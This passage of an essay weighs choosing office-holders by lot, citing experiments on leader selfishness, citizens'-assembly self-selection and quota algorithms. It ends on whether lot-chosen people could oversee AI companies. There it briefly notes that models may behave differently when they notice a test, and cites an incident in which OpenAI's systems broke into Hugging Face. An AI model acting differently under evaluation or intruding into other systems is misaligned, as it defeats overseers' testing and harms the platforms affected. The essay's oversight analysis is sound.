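Swedish mayors had about the same cognitive and leadership scores as chief executives of companies with 25 to 249 employees, but lawyers, economists and especially doctors had higher cognitive scores than either. Doctors averaged 7.4, more than a standard deviation above the population mean. Ministers or boards usually appoint the heads of safety regulators and inspectorates, often from professions like these. Choosing those heads by lot from all adults would therefore probably sacrifice more ability than choosing a town council by lot, and would also lose the professionals' years of training.

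The findings on personality carry over less well. An appointed inspector doesn't have to campaign or enjoy publicity, so the post should attract narcissists less than a seat in parliament would. Greedy people might still want it for the industry jobs available afterwards. Anderson's workplace findings are probably a better guide to appointments than elections are, and they suggest that ordinary promotion neither favours unpleasant people nor keeps them out. But his participants were mostly in their thirties and worked at many levels, and competition for a few very senior posts may select for different traits. None of these studies followed people into regulatory jobs.

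The message that worked in Pakistan may not attract good inspectors either. Gulzar and Khan contrast their result with an experiment in Zambia, where advertisements for public health jobs recruited better performers when they stressed career prospects than when they appealed to helping the community. Village councillors decide what to spend money on, so it matters a great deal whose interests they care about, whereas health workers carry out a defined task that rewards skill. An inspector's job has elements of both. A regulator could find out which appeal works by sending differently worded advertisements to similar groups of professionals, then tracking who applies and how well those hired do the job.

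## Whether the person or the office does the harm

Rewording an advertisement changes who applies for a post, and a lottery changes who gets it, but neither helps much if the post corrupts whoever holds it. Klaas thinks both that bad people seek power and that power makes people worse. Candidates may also start out no worse than anybody else but gain a sense of entitlement from beating their rivals. All three explanations would lead to the same scandals, but a lottery would prevent only some of them.

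Suppose that 30% of the people elected to some office abuse it, and that 10% of all adults would abuse any office they held. The table shows how often office-holders chosen in other ways would abuse the office if each explanation alone accounted for the abuse. The figures for bad candidates assume that voters can't tell bad candidates from good ones.

| Cause of the abuse | Elected | Drawn from the candidates | Drawn from all adults |
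|---|---|---|---|
| Bad people seek the office | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Power spoils whoever holds it | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Winning breeds entitlement | 30% | 10% | 10% |

A qualified lottery chooses at random among the candidates, so apart from reducing favouritism, it helps only if the harm comes from winning a competition for office. A lottery among all adults also helps if the wrong people run for office. If holding power causes the harm, a country has to change the office itself, for example with shorter terms, closer audits or narrower powers.

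It is hard to tell from how real office-holders behave which of these causes is at work, but experimenters can separate them by assigning power themselves.

### Leaders who never asked for power

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) appointed leaders at random in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. None of the leaders had sought or won the position, so neither self-selection nor a sense of entitlement from winning could explain how the leaders behaved.

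The first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of them leaders. Each leader divided points, worth 5.6 US cents each, with anonymous followers in the same room. By default the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give everyone 210, or take an extra 50, which reduced the followers' combined points by 60. To vary power, the experimenters gave leaders either one follower or three, and offered some leaders a fourth option of taking an extra 150, which reduced the followers' combined points by 180.

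Choosing leaders by lot did not keep them from abusing their position. About 39% of leaders with one follower and no fourth option enriched themselves at the group's expense. The share was 61% with three followers, 59% with the fourth option, and 78% with both.

These figures may overstate how much power changes people. The fourth option offered a bigger prize, $8.40 instead of $2.80. It may also have seemed less cruel, because three followers shared the loss, so each lost 20 points instead of 60 when the leader took an extra 50. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a leader who raids public funds also takes only a little from each citizen. The experiment shows that ordinary people give in to temptation more often when the prize is larger and each victim loses less. This matters for a lottery whether or not power changes anyone's character, because whoever holds the office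 faces that temptation.

Their explanation is that power weakens the discomfort of breaking a social norm. In their model, a leader who takes an amount *x* gets this much satisfaction:

*L* + *lx* − *k*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is what the leader starts with, *l* is the gain from each unit taken, and *n* is the norm, the most that other people consider fair to take. Each unit beyond *n* causes the leader discomfort, *k*, which falls as power, *p*, rises. Suppose each unit brings the leader $1. If going beyond the norm feels like losing $1.20 a unit, the leader stops at the norm. If power reduces that discomfort to 80 cents a unit, the leader takes as much as the rules allow. On this account, a fairly small change in conscience can change behaviour a lot.

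### What happened to the honest leaders

The second experiment tested whether honest people resist being corrupted by power. Weeks beforehand, the students completed a personality questionnaire that measured honesty among other traits. On the day of the experiment, before anyone knew who would lead, they said what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% named the selfish option, and the experimenters told everyone the result.

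The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower. Of these leaders, 72 were randomly chosen to get two more followers in the second stage and a more lucrative selfish option in the third, while the other 96 continued as before. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 53% of those with little power chose a selfish option at least once in the last two stages, compared with 81% of those given more power.

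Students who had scored as honest made fewer selfish choices at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of extra power. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone in their saliva.

Honest leaders were still less selfish than others in the last stage, though the gap had narrowed. The correlations in the paper imply that a leader one standard deviation more honest than average made about 0.5 fewer selfish choices out of five. Extra power added about one selfish choice, after adjusting for a chance difference between the two groups at the start. To offset that, a lottery would have to produce leaders about two standard deviations more honest, a much bigger gap than studies have found between people who seek office and people who don't.

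### Whether winning makes people selfish

The idea that winning breeds entitlement has some direct support. *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (Schurr and Ritov, 2016) found in five studies that people who had beaten others in a contest were more dishonest afterwards than the losers, even in an unrelated task. According to Scientific American's *How Winning Leads to Cheating*, participants who had outplayed their peers cheated when reporting a dice roll, but those who had won a lottery did not. If this happened in politics, office-holders chosen by lot would be more honest than elected ones, even if candidates were as decent as everyone else.

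However, the finding may not be reliable. In *Does Competitive Winning Increase Subsequent Cheating?*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended one of the experiments, with a plan they had registered in advance, and found no evidence that winners cheated more.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on leaders. They put 864 students from two universities in Zurich into 144 groups of six and gave everyone 30 general-knowledge questions to answer under time pressure. The top scorer became leader in 48 groups. Another 48 groups drew a leader by lot from all six members, and the remaining 48 drew one from the top three scorers, a method based on Basel's old rules for appointing professors.

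Each leader then chose one of four ways to split a pot of money, in units worth about 11 US cents.

| Leader's share | Each follower's share | Group's total |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| 270 | 130 | 920 |
| 370 | 10 | 420 |

The group's total fell sharply as the leader took more. A leader who took 370 instead of 220 gained about $16 and cost the five followers a total of about $99. Berger and colleagues counted the last two splits as selfish. They also asked the students to guess how many questions they had answered correctly, and called those who guessed too high overconfident. The next table combines their results. The figures for the other leaders, who guessed correctly or too low, are the total minus the figures for the overconfident leaders.

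| | Top scorer | Drawn from all six | Drawn from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' average score | 15.5 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Leaders' lead over followers | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Selfish choices, all leaders | 15 of 48 (31%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| Selfish choices, overconfident leaders | 11 of 28 (39%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Selfish choices, other leaders | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |

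Leaders drawn fairly from all six members should on average have no lead, and chance would produce a lead as large as 2.2 correct answers less than 1% of the time. (The article's text puts the lead at about 1.5, but its results tables give 2.2.) Because of this chance lead, leaders drawn from all six scored almost as well as those drawn from the top three, which would not usually happen.

### Who the draw restrained

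Berger and colleagues conclude that a draw among the best candidates reduces hubris, which they define as the abuse of power by overconfident people. They argue that winning a contest confirms such people's belief that they are exceptional, while being chosen by lot reminds them that they were lucky. The reported benefit therefore applies only to overconfident leaders. Across all leaders, the three methods differed by at most two selfish choices out of 48, and the correlation between each method and selfishness was between −0.03 and 0.03.

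The regression results show the same contrast. After a contest, each extra question by which leaders overestimated their score raised the odds of a selfish choice by about 23%. After a draw among the top three, it lowered them by about 29%. After a draw from the whole group, overestimation made hardly any difference. The gap between the contest and the draw among the top three is unlikely to be due to chance. Overconfident leaders chose selfishly less often after that draw than after the contest, while the rest did so more often. Berger and colleagues call the result for underconfident leaders inconclusive and leave it for later research. Perhaps people who doubt their own ability treat a lucky draw as a chance that won't come again, as Landa and Pevnick fear members of a lottery-chosen legislature would.

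The result is also harder to trust because the experimenters asked students to estimate their scores after telling them whether they would lead. Someone who has just learned that she had the highest score in her group has good reason to guess higher, while someone picked from the whole group has learned nothing about her score. The overconfident leaders in the three sets of groups may therefore have been different kinds of people. Only the comparison of all 48 leaders in one set with all 48 in another avoids this problem, and it shows almost no effect.

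Even so, the draw might help where most candidates are overconfident. At the rates in the table, a draw among the top three would reduce selfish choices if more than about 46% of leaders were overconfident. If 80% were, the rate of selfish choices would fall from about 35% to 18%. Berger and colleagues cite research that found chief executives more narcissistic than students. They suspect that contests favour overconfident people, but their experiment couldn't test this. The estimate for overconfident leaders after the draw is also based on only three selfish choices among 25 people.

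They also considered whether top scorers took more because people thought they deserved it. They told 168 other students how each kind of leader had been chosen and how well such leaders had scored, and asked which split was most appropriate. Only 7% approved of a selfish split for leaders who had won the contest, but 31% of those leaders had made one.

Leaders' earlier behavior predicted their choices much better than how they got the position. At the start of the session, the students had played a game in which they could return half of their money to a partner who had trusted them or keep it all. The correlation between keeping it all and later making a selfish choice as leader was 0.41. That supports the view that it matters who gets power, but not the view that winning it makes people worse.

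### Competence against misuse

A draw among the top three might prevent some abuse, but it also gives up some competence. Berger and colleagues model this trade-off with four kinds of leader, each with a different value to an organisation after wages. A competent leader is worth *A* if well behaved and *B* if not. An incompetent leader is worth *C* if well behaved and *D* if he or she misuses power. The researchers assume that *A* is the largest value and *D* the smallest, with *B* above zero and *C* below it.

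A share *p* of candidates are competent, and a screen that costs *s* judges each of them correctly with probability *q*. Winning a contest brings out bad behaviour in some people, so only a share *t* of the winners behave well. The value of a contest is then:

*qp*[*tA* + (1 − *t*)*B*] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)[*tC* + (1 − *t*)*D*] − *s*

The first part covers competent candidates whom the screen rightly accepts, and the second covers incompetent ones whom it accepts by mistake. In the model, adding a draw removes the harmful effect of winning but gives incompetent candidates a better chance, represented by *r*:

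(1 − *r*)*qp*[*A* + *B*] + *r*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)[*C* + *D*] − *s*

Berger and colleagues claim to prove that some value of *r* always makes the draw better than the contest. The proof fails because the brackets contain the average value of two kinds of leader in the contest formula, but the sum of their values in the draw formula. If every candidate were competent, the screen were perfect and *r* were close to zero, the draw would be worth nearly *A* + *B*, the combined value of two leaders, even though it picks only one. With averages in both formulas, a contest with a perfect screen would beat the draw whenever at least half of its winners behaved well.

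A draw is still worthwhile if it prevents more harm from misuse than it causes through lost competence. In the experiment, leaders drawn from the top three scored 3.4 points lower than contest winners and made selfish choices 4 percentage points less often. The draw therefore gave up about 82 correct answers, spread over 24 leaders, for each selfish choice it prevented. If every leader had been overconfident and the loss of competence were the same, it would have given up about 13. Whether either trade-off is worthwhile depends on the post, and the experiment can't settle it because a leader's knowledge had no effect on how much money the group received.

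Ranking *B* above *C* is also open to doubt. It means that an able leader who abuses power is worth more than an honest one who is bad at the job. That may be true of an overpaid chief executive whose company makes good products. It is much less plausible for inspectors, since an able but corrupt one can make a dangerous factory look safe, while an honest but mediocre one will at least report what he notices.

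The model does not support drawing leaders from everyone. In one simulation, the contest was at least as good as a pure lottery even when 80% of managers behaved badly, as long as the screen was right at least 73% of the time.

### Groups with randomly chosen leaders

Choosing a leader by lot might also change how everyone else behaves. *Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (Haslam, McGarty and colleagues, 1998) found that small groups with randomly chosen leaders did better on a survival task than groups with systematically chosen ones. *Perceived Random Leader Selection in Work Groups* (Marsh, 2008) describes the method. Each group imagined being stranded somewhere inhospitable and ranked items by usefulness, and the researchers compared the ranking with one by experts. The "random" leader was the member whose surname came first in the alphabet. Other groups chose their own leader or were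 led by the member who scored highest on a questionnaire about leadership skills.

The first experiment had 188 participants and the second had 167. In the second, groups with random leaders also did better than groups with no leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision afterwards. Haslam and colleagues also asked other people to predict the results, and none of them predicted them correctly, according to Martin (2003). The researchers' explanation is that singling out one person as the best draws attention to differences between members and weakens their sense of belonging to a group.

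This could be an effect of winning or of selection. The questionnaire relied on people's own descriptions, so it may have picked those who thought most highly of their abilities. An experiment by Henningsen and colleagues (2004), which Marsh summarises, comes closer to separating the two. They chose every leader by surname but told some groups that the leader had been picked for leadership credentials. These groups made worse decisions than groups who knew the choice was random when the leader's information pointed to the best decision, but better ones when it pointed to a worse decision. Members seem to have resisted leaders they believed were chosen on merit and gone along with those they believed were chosen at random.

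The result has had one partial replication, *(Un)easy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown* (Ahuja, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019). It divided 119 women at a college in Delhi into 21 groups, seven for each method. Each group ranked 15 items, and its error could range from 0 to 112. The average error was 82 with a leader drawn by lot, 87 with one chosen by questionnaire and 86 with no leader. The analysis treated each member as a separate result, although everyone in a group shared one score. With only seven groups for each method, differences this small could easily be chance. All three kinds of group also did worse than guessing, since a random ordering of the items would have an average error of about 75, so the task is probably a poor measure of good leadership.

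Other experiments contradict Haslam's. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 1965 study by Goldman and Fraas in which groups did best with leaders chosen for their ability at the task, and next best with elected ones. In a 2014 study by Brandts and colleagues, elected leaders improved their groups' results significantly more than randomly chosen ones did. Asking people to describe their own leadership skills may be a poor way to choose a leader, and testing them on the relevant skill may be a good one.

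De Morree (2026), in *Leadership selection methods*, reports that Haslam and colleagues themselves think random choice works best when a group has a clear shared goal and tends to work democratically. A committee that agrees on its goal might fit that description. But a safety regulator often has to overrule people who want quick approval, so loyalty to the group could do harm there.

### From student groups to public offices

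Nearly all of these participants were students, who held power for less than an hour and risked little. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, leaders earned $59 on average and at most $98. A minister or regulator can gain far more by pleasing an industry. In the first experiment, more leaders were selfish when the prize was bigger, so small stakes may make people look more honest than they would be in office.

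The leaders in these experiments, however, faced no punishment. They were anonymous, broke no rule and had no further term to lose, so only conscience could restrain them. A selfish choice in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the same person would take a bribe with auditors and journalists watching.

A general-knowledge quiz takes a few minutes, while a politician may have spent twenty years defeating rivals, so politicians could feel much more entitled than the students did. But someone drawn by lot for a twelve-year term would also have years to get used to deference and privileges. If power spoils people gradually, the method of choosing them will matter less the longer they stay in office.

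The student leaders also decided alone, whereas most lotteries under discussion would fill a legislature or a jury. Suppose that a panel of twelve needs seven votes to enrich itself at the public's expense, and that its members vote as the randomly appointed leaders in the first Swiss experiment chose. If each member has a 39% chance of voting selfishly, the rate among leaders with the least power, a selfish majority will form about 14% of the time. If the chance is 78%, the rate among leaders with the most power, it will form about 97% of the time. Requiring a majority therefore protects the public only if most members would resist the temptation on their own, and in that experiment the leaders' choices depended heavily on how much power they had.

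## Whether a lottery escapes self-selection

How well a panel resists temptation depends partly on who serves on it. Modern organisers invite people at random, but those people choose whether to reply, whether to turn up and how much to say. Athens likewise drew most of its officials from volunteers.

### From letter to seat

Most of the recent evidence comes from citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot spend several days or weekends studying a question and then recommend policy. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers usually fill the seats. They send thousands of letters to people chosen at random, and those willing to serve join a pool of volunteers. A second draw fills the panel from this pool, subject to quotas for gender, age, education and other traits that bear on the subject. A panel of 40 might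 have to include between 19 and 21 women, for example.

Typically only 2% to 5% of people invited by lottery accept. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households containing about 60,000 eligible people. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1,715 of them, or about 2.9%, volunteered for the 110 seats. The pool of volunteers was therefore self-selected, even though the households were chosen at random.

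Those who remain are not a cross-section of the public. In the British case, highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* reports that people with lower social status, less spare time and less interest in politics are less likely to attend. Lisbon drew its assembly without quotas, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that its members were more likely to have white-collar jobs and more formal education, as elected officials are.

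Quotas can correct such imbalances only if the pool contains enough people from each group. Just four of the British volunteers said they were not at all concerned about climate change. People with that view should have had six or seven seats, based on their share of the population.

### Equal chances or a balanced panel

Quotas also make volunteers' chances unequal. Suppose 100 people volunteer for ten seats, 80 of them are graduates, and the quotas require five graduates and five non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 6.25% chance of a seat and each non-graduate a 25% chance, whereas a plain draw would give everyone 10%. No method can close that gap and still meet the quotas. With six or seven traits to balance at once, however, a huge number of panels would meet the quotas, and the organisers' software determines how likely each panel is to be chosen.

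Older software picked panel members one at a time without controlling each volunteer's overall chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues tested a widely used version, which they call LEGACY, on ten real pools. In one pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats. Equal odds would have given each a 6.4% chance, but LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. It tended to exclude people with many traits that were overrepresented in the pool.

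Their replacement, LEXIMIN, assigns probabilities to a set of panels that meet the quotas, then draws one panel. It chooses the probabilities to make the lowest chance of a seat for any volunteer as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. In the same pool, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%. Across the ten pools, it was between 26% and 65% of the chance each volunteer would have if all chances were equal.

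LEXIMIN evens out chances among volunteers, which is different from evening them out among everyone who might get a letter. The 2020 paper attempts the harder task. If *q* is a person's chance of volunteering when invited, and there are *k* seats, a volunteer's chance in the second draw should be:

*k* × (1/*q*) ÷ (the sum of 1/*q* over all volunteers)

Once both have volunteered, someone who had a 1% chance of volunteering is therefore four times as likely to get a seat as someone who had a 4% chance. These differences cancel out, so both had the same chance of serving before the letters went out.

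Nobody can directly observe *q*, the probability that a person would volunteer if invited, because people who ignore the letter don't fill in a form. Flanigan and colleagues estimated it by comparing the British volunteers with 1,915 people from a general survey. Their model multiplies a baseline rate by one factor for each recorded trait, such as age group or region. In a simulated population, the method gave everyone close to an equal chance of serving, while older software gave some people less than half that chance. But this result depends on the estimates being correct, and therefore on the recorded traits explaining all the differences in willingness.

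### What quotas miss

That assumption fails if some people volunteer because they want influence. Suppose that 10% of people are unfit and accept invitations at a rate of 6%, compared with 3% for everyone else. Of 10,000 people invited, 60 unfit people and 270 others volunteer, so about 18% of the pool is unfit. If the share of unfit people and their acceptance rate are the same in every age group, sex and level of education, a panel that meets the quotas will also be about 18% unfit on average. In a 110-seat assembly, that is 20 members, compared with 11 in a compulsory draw. The 2020 method would not help, because it would estimate everybody's willingness at 3.3% and leave the unfit twice as likely to serve as everyone else.

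Balancing a panel on a visible trait helps very little, even if the trait is linked to unfitness. If 15% of men and 5% of women were unfit, with the same acceptance rates as before, 17.8% of a panel with equal numbers of men and women would be unfit, compared with 18.2% of the pool.

Organisers could ask volunteers how much they want influence and set a quota for each answer. They would need to know how common each answer is in the population and get honest replies from the people with most reason to lie. Even ordinary quotas reward lying. In the example with 80 graduates, one who claimed to have no degree would raise her chance of a seat from about 6% to about 24%.

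LEXIMIN can be especially easy to exploit in this way because it may give people with rare combinations of traits a very high chance of being selected. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) discuss an alternative called Minimax, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible. That limits what a liar can gain, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

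De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead make every valid panel equally likely. Their algorithm counts the possible panels and uses the counts to pick one, because repeatedly drawing names at random until a panel met the quotas would take far too long. It worked on 78 of 86 real cases. Under certain assumptions about the pool, they prove that it limits the gains from lying as well as any method can. Volunteers' chances are somewhat less equal than under LEXIMIN.

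They also tested what happens to traits without quotas by deleting one quota category at a time, such as age, and checking how often the resulting panels still met its quotas. LEXIMIN in its usual form chooses among relatively few panels, and in many cases none of them met the deleted quotas. The new method's panels met them more often. However, the new method makes the panel resemble a random sample of the volunteers, so if 18% of the volunteers are unfit, we can't expect a smaller share of the panel to be unfit.

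### How people who accept differ

Several studies have compared participants with the public on traits that quotas had not balanced. In *Fair Enough?*, a study of Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly, Paulis, Pilet and colleagues note that participants in such assemblies tend to be more engaged with politics or the issue under debate. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) compared survey responses from members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which began in 2019, with those of a representative sample of the population. The two groups had similar political leanings, but the members were more concerned about the environment and trusted other people more.

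Austria's Good Council of 2024 is a stronger test because its organisers tried hard to avoid self-selection. The heiress Marlene Engelhorn set it up to discuss the distribution of wealth and give away €25 million of her money. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers invited 10,000 people and offered members €1,200 a weekend, with childcare and interpreters. About 14% volunteered, several times the usual rate. The organisers then used the LEXIMIN algorithm to pick 50 members who closely matched the population in 35 categories, including some attitudes. Even so, the members were more politically engaged than the public and more in favour of redistribution. Volunteers who were not selected averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 meant supporting taxes on both wealth and inheritance.

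Locus of control, the degree to which people believe their own actions decide what happens to them, is probably the closest trait to a wish for influence that anyone has measured. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) studied nine one-day assemblies about the pandemic, for which the Austrian statistics office invited 14,999 people. Participants averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.50 in a survey of the public. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant outscored nearly three-quarters of the public. The survey targeted people under 60, and older participants scored somewhat higher, so age may account for part of the gap.

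People seem to stay away when they doubt they have anything useful to contribute. Bechtold and colleagues cite interviews by the political scientist Vincent Jacquet with 34 people who had turned down places in three Belgian assemblies. They therefore tried rewording the letter. The standard version asked for ideas and solutions, while another said only that the organisers wanted to hear different personal perspectives. The second version raised acceptances by about 17%, and the participants it recruited scored about 0.13 points lower on locus of control, though most of the gap remained.

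None of these differences is a vice. A person can believe in her own effectiveness without wanting to control others, and someone who follows politics may prepare better than someone who doesn't. These studies did not measure honesty, so the acceptance rates of 6% and 3% are guesses. The unfit could even be less likely to accept than everyone else, since people may accept out of a sense of duty. If the unfit accepted at 3% and everyone else at 6%, about 5% of the panel would be unfit, and a voluntary lottery would select fewer unfit people than a compulsory one.

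### Leaving and speaking up

Self-selection continues after the second draw. The French convention summoned 178 people, of whom 104 attended every session, 56 attended some, ten never came and eight dropped out. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined 25 American and Canadian assemblies and found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without secure housing and those with the least education. Illness, a childcare problem or an unexpected work shift can force anybody to withdraw, but people with little money have fewer ways to get around such problems.

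Organisers must choose replacements before they know who will leave. Some pick an entire second panel, which is expensive. Assos and colleagues instead use records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of leaving, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts, and choose the replacements who would best restore the quotas on average. When they assumed the estimates were right, a reserve list half the size of the panel did as well as picking replacements from the whole pool after members had left.

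The method did less well when Assos and colleagues tested it on the people who had actually left three American assemblies, and its predictions were accurate for only one. For the other two, a version that treated everyone as equally likely to leave did best, though one of those assemblies had lost only one person. They also warn that their method picks replacements without any randomness, which could make it easier for people to manipulate their way onto a panel. A replacement matches the visible traits of the person who left, but not necessarily their level of interest, so if the least interested members tend to leave, the panel will become more interested over time.

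The members who stay do not have equal influence. At the French convention's first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the carbon tax to limit emissions. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted economists who were explaining the arguments for and against the tax, and said they were not there to make up for the government's failings. The convention never returned to the subject. By the last session, 57% of those voting favoured waiting five years before discussing any increase. Those who interrupted may have voiced a doubt that many others shared, since the tax had set off the Yellow Vest protests a year earlier. But they ended the discussion before the others could hear the full arguments, which no quota could have prevented.

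Rules can give determined members more power. The Good Council decided by consent, so one member with a serious objection could halt a decision until the others addressed the objection or the member agreed to have it only recorded.

Some members also later seek power elsewhere. About a dozen members of the French convention became public figures, and at least six joined leading parties and ran for office, some of them successfully. The lottery had given them a platform they did not have to campaign for. In Austria, by contrast, members of the Good Council were no more politically active afterwards than volunteers who had not been selected.

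### Pay, protection and compulsion

Pay can bring in people who would otherwise ignore an invitation. Haselmayer (2025), in *Participation in the Good Council*, found that money mattered most to the unemployed, people less interested in politics and those who knew less about the subject. Assemblies usually miss these people. French members received €84 a day (€1,462 in total), plus help with childcare and lost income. Good Council members who attended all six weekends earned €7,200.

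The effect of pay on the share of unfit members depends on whom it attracts. If pay raised both acceptance rates in the example by ten percentage points, to 16% for the unfit and 13% for everyone else, the unfit share would fall from 18% to 12%. If it raised the rate for the unfit by twenty points instead, to 26%, the share would stay at 18%. The Danish students who cheated at dice cared more about money than the honest ones did, which is a reason for caution about very high pay.

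Job protection carries less of this risk because it removes an obstacle without offering a reward. It should most help people who would like to serve but fear their employer's reaction, including some who now drop out at the last minute. Home visits might reach people who distrust official letters or doubt they have anything to offer. Gulzar and Khan's fieldworkers recruited candidates in Pakistan partly by visiting them, but the experiment did not compare visits with letters. Visitors also have more opportunity than letter-writers to encourage the people they like.

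Compulsory service is the only remedy that addresses self-selection directly, and courts in many countries already use it for trial juries. It works imperfectly if people can get out of it. Suppose that everyone must serve unless a court excuses them, and that keen people seldom ask to be excused. If 90% of the unfit and 80% of everyone else end up serving, about 11% of the panel will be unfit. That is far closer to the population's 10% than to the voluntary draw's 18%, so a court can excuse people with good reasons without raising the unfit share much.

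Supporters of the lot disagree about whether to extend compulsory service to lawmaking, according to *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), a post on Equality by Lot. Those who want short-lived legislative juries on the Athenian model favour something close to compulsory service, because otherwise the jury will not represent the public accurately. Supporters of a full legislature chosen by lot call compulsion "disastrous", since it is hard to see how conscripts could do all the work of elected members.

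Both sides may be right about the bodies they have in mind. Two weeks on one of Bagg's juries would burden most people little more than serving on a trial jury does. Over three years in a legislature, a shopkeeper could lose her business or a surgeon his skills. Guerrero's worry that conscripts would not do their best is therefore stronger in a legislature. If conscripts let the staff decide, compulsion would keep ambitious people out of the seats but give power to staff who had applied for their jobs.

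Compulsion is harder still to justify for a post that demands rare skills, because the duty falls on very few people. Suppose 500 people in a country are qualified to fill five inspectors' posts, each with a three-year term that nobody serves twice. Over a thirty-year career, 50 of them would have to serve, or one in ten. Some would let their qualifications lapse to avoid serving, and students might choose another field. Plato could justify compelling his philosophers partly because the city had paid for their education, but most modern specialists have not agreed to serve in return for their training.

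A state could instead make only the first step compulsory. Everyone drawn would have to attend a paid introductory day, hear what the work involved and then decide whether to accept. People who had underrated themselves might change their minds, although self-selection would remain. Organisers would also learn who declines, information that the 2020 method lacks.

### The people nobody draws

Other people have power over the result even if the draw of members is perfect. Engelhorn chose the Good Council's subject because she thought the government was doing too little about inequality. The members learned a lot about the distribution of wealth and moved towards agreement on taxes with a €1 million allowance. Disslbacher and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the effect of information from the effects of discussion or the persuasive setting.

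The French convention had an unusually large staff. The prime minister named two people from think tanks to chair its governance committee, and they appointed 13 others. Convention members took turns filling two seats. The committee divided the work into five themes built around the use of energy, which left nuclear power largely unaddressed. It also invited most of the expert witnesses, did not always explain its choices and passed over some of the members' requests. Giraudet and colleagues, who watched the sessions, saw advisers push for some measures and dismiss others. Expert speakers took turns but had no chance to challenge each other's evidence. Of 65 members who answered a survey at the last full session, 92% named the invited experts among the most important sources of their opinions.

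The committee set the voting rules too, and told the members only a few hours before the vote. It grouped the 150 proposals into 44 blocks, so a member could reject one measure only by rejecting its whole block. Members approved 43 of the 44 blocks, nearly all with majorities of 85% or more. Giraudet and colleagues think the grouping contributed to those majorities.

They nonetheless conclude that the members remained fully responsible for the result. (Landemore, who wants government by such bodies, is a co-author.) Good evidence supports this view. Members dropped the carbon tax although the committee had planned a group on it, and they voted against putting their technical proposals to a referendum although prominent organisers had encouraged one. Only seven of 63 members said the committee had proposed measures that members hadn't thought of, while 27 said so of the invited experts. But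 this evidence mainly shows that members could resist pressure they noticed. Members had much less chance to object to an expert they never heard or a subject missing from the programme.

Staff also stay longer than the members they serve. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, recruited 29 panels in 2020. Somebody who wanted lasting influence over policy would do better to apply for a job running assemblies than to hope to be drawn for one. There is no evidence that facilitators are less honest than other people, but they choose their work, so drawing members by lot does not keep power-seekers out of these jobs. Competitive hiring, fixed terms and published records of who picked each witness would subject staff to the checks that Athens applied to its magistrates. Members could also hold a majority on the committee that sets the agenda, though at first they would know less about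 running an assembly than the staff they supervised.

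## Whether people chosen by lot could fill technical AI oversight roles

Few people have the skills for the most technical parts of AI oversight, so a draw among them would probably have to be voluntary. It would need many volunteers who understand the systems and are independent of the companies that build them. Some oversight work needs no specialists, so whether people chosen by lot could fill these roles depends on which tasks a government gives them.

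### What the work involves

A government that oversees AI companies has to decide how much risk the public should accept, such as whether a company can release a model that speeds up medical research but makes cyberattacks a little easier. It also needs people to check whether companies keep their commitments, such as a promise to test each model before employees use it. Others must assess test results and safety arguments, in which a company explains why it thinks a model is safe enough. Somebody also has to control access to the most powerful systems and be able to halt one that misbehaves. The table roughly shows what each task demands.

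| Task | Knowledge | Time to decide | Secrets | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | A plain account of the risks and benefits | Months | Few | Several weeks |
| Checking commitments | Ability to weigh documents and testimony | Weeks | Some company records | One case |
| Assessing tests and safety arguments | Years of technical training | Days to months | Unreleased models, training methods | Months or years |
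| Controlling access or halting a system | Close knowledge of the company's systems | Minutes or hours | Security controls | Continuous |

People in technical oversight roles, such as assessing tests and controlling systems, must judge specialised evidence about AI systems. Assessors need a long time because testing a finished model reveals only some of the risks, and models may behave differently when they notice a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do damage inside a company long before its release, and that the danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. It gives the example of an attack in which OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version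 could not have caught it.

Safety arguments also take a lot of checking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

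### Who oversees the companies now

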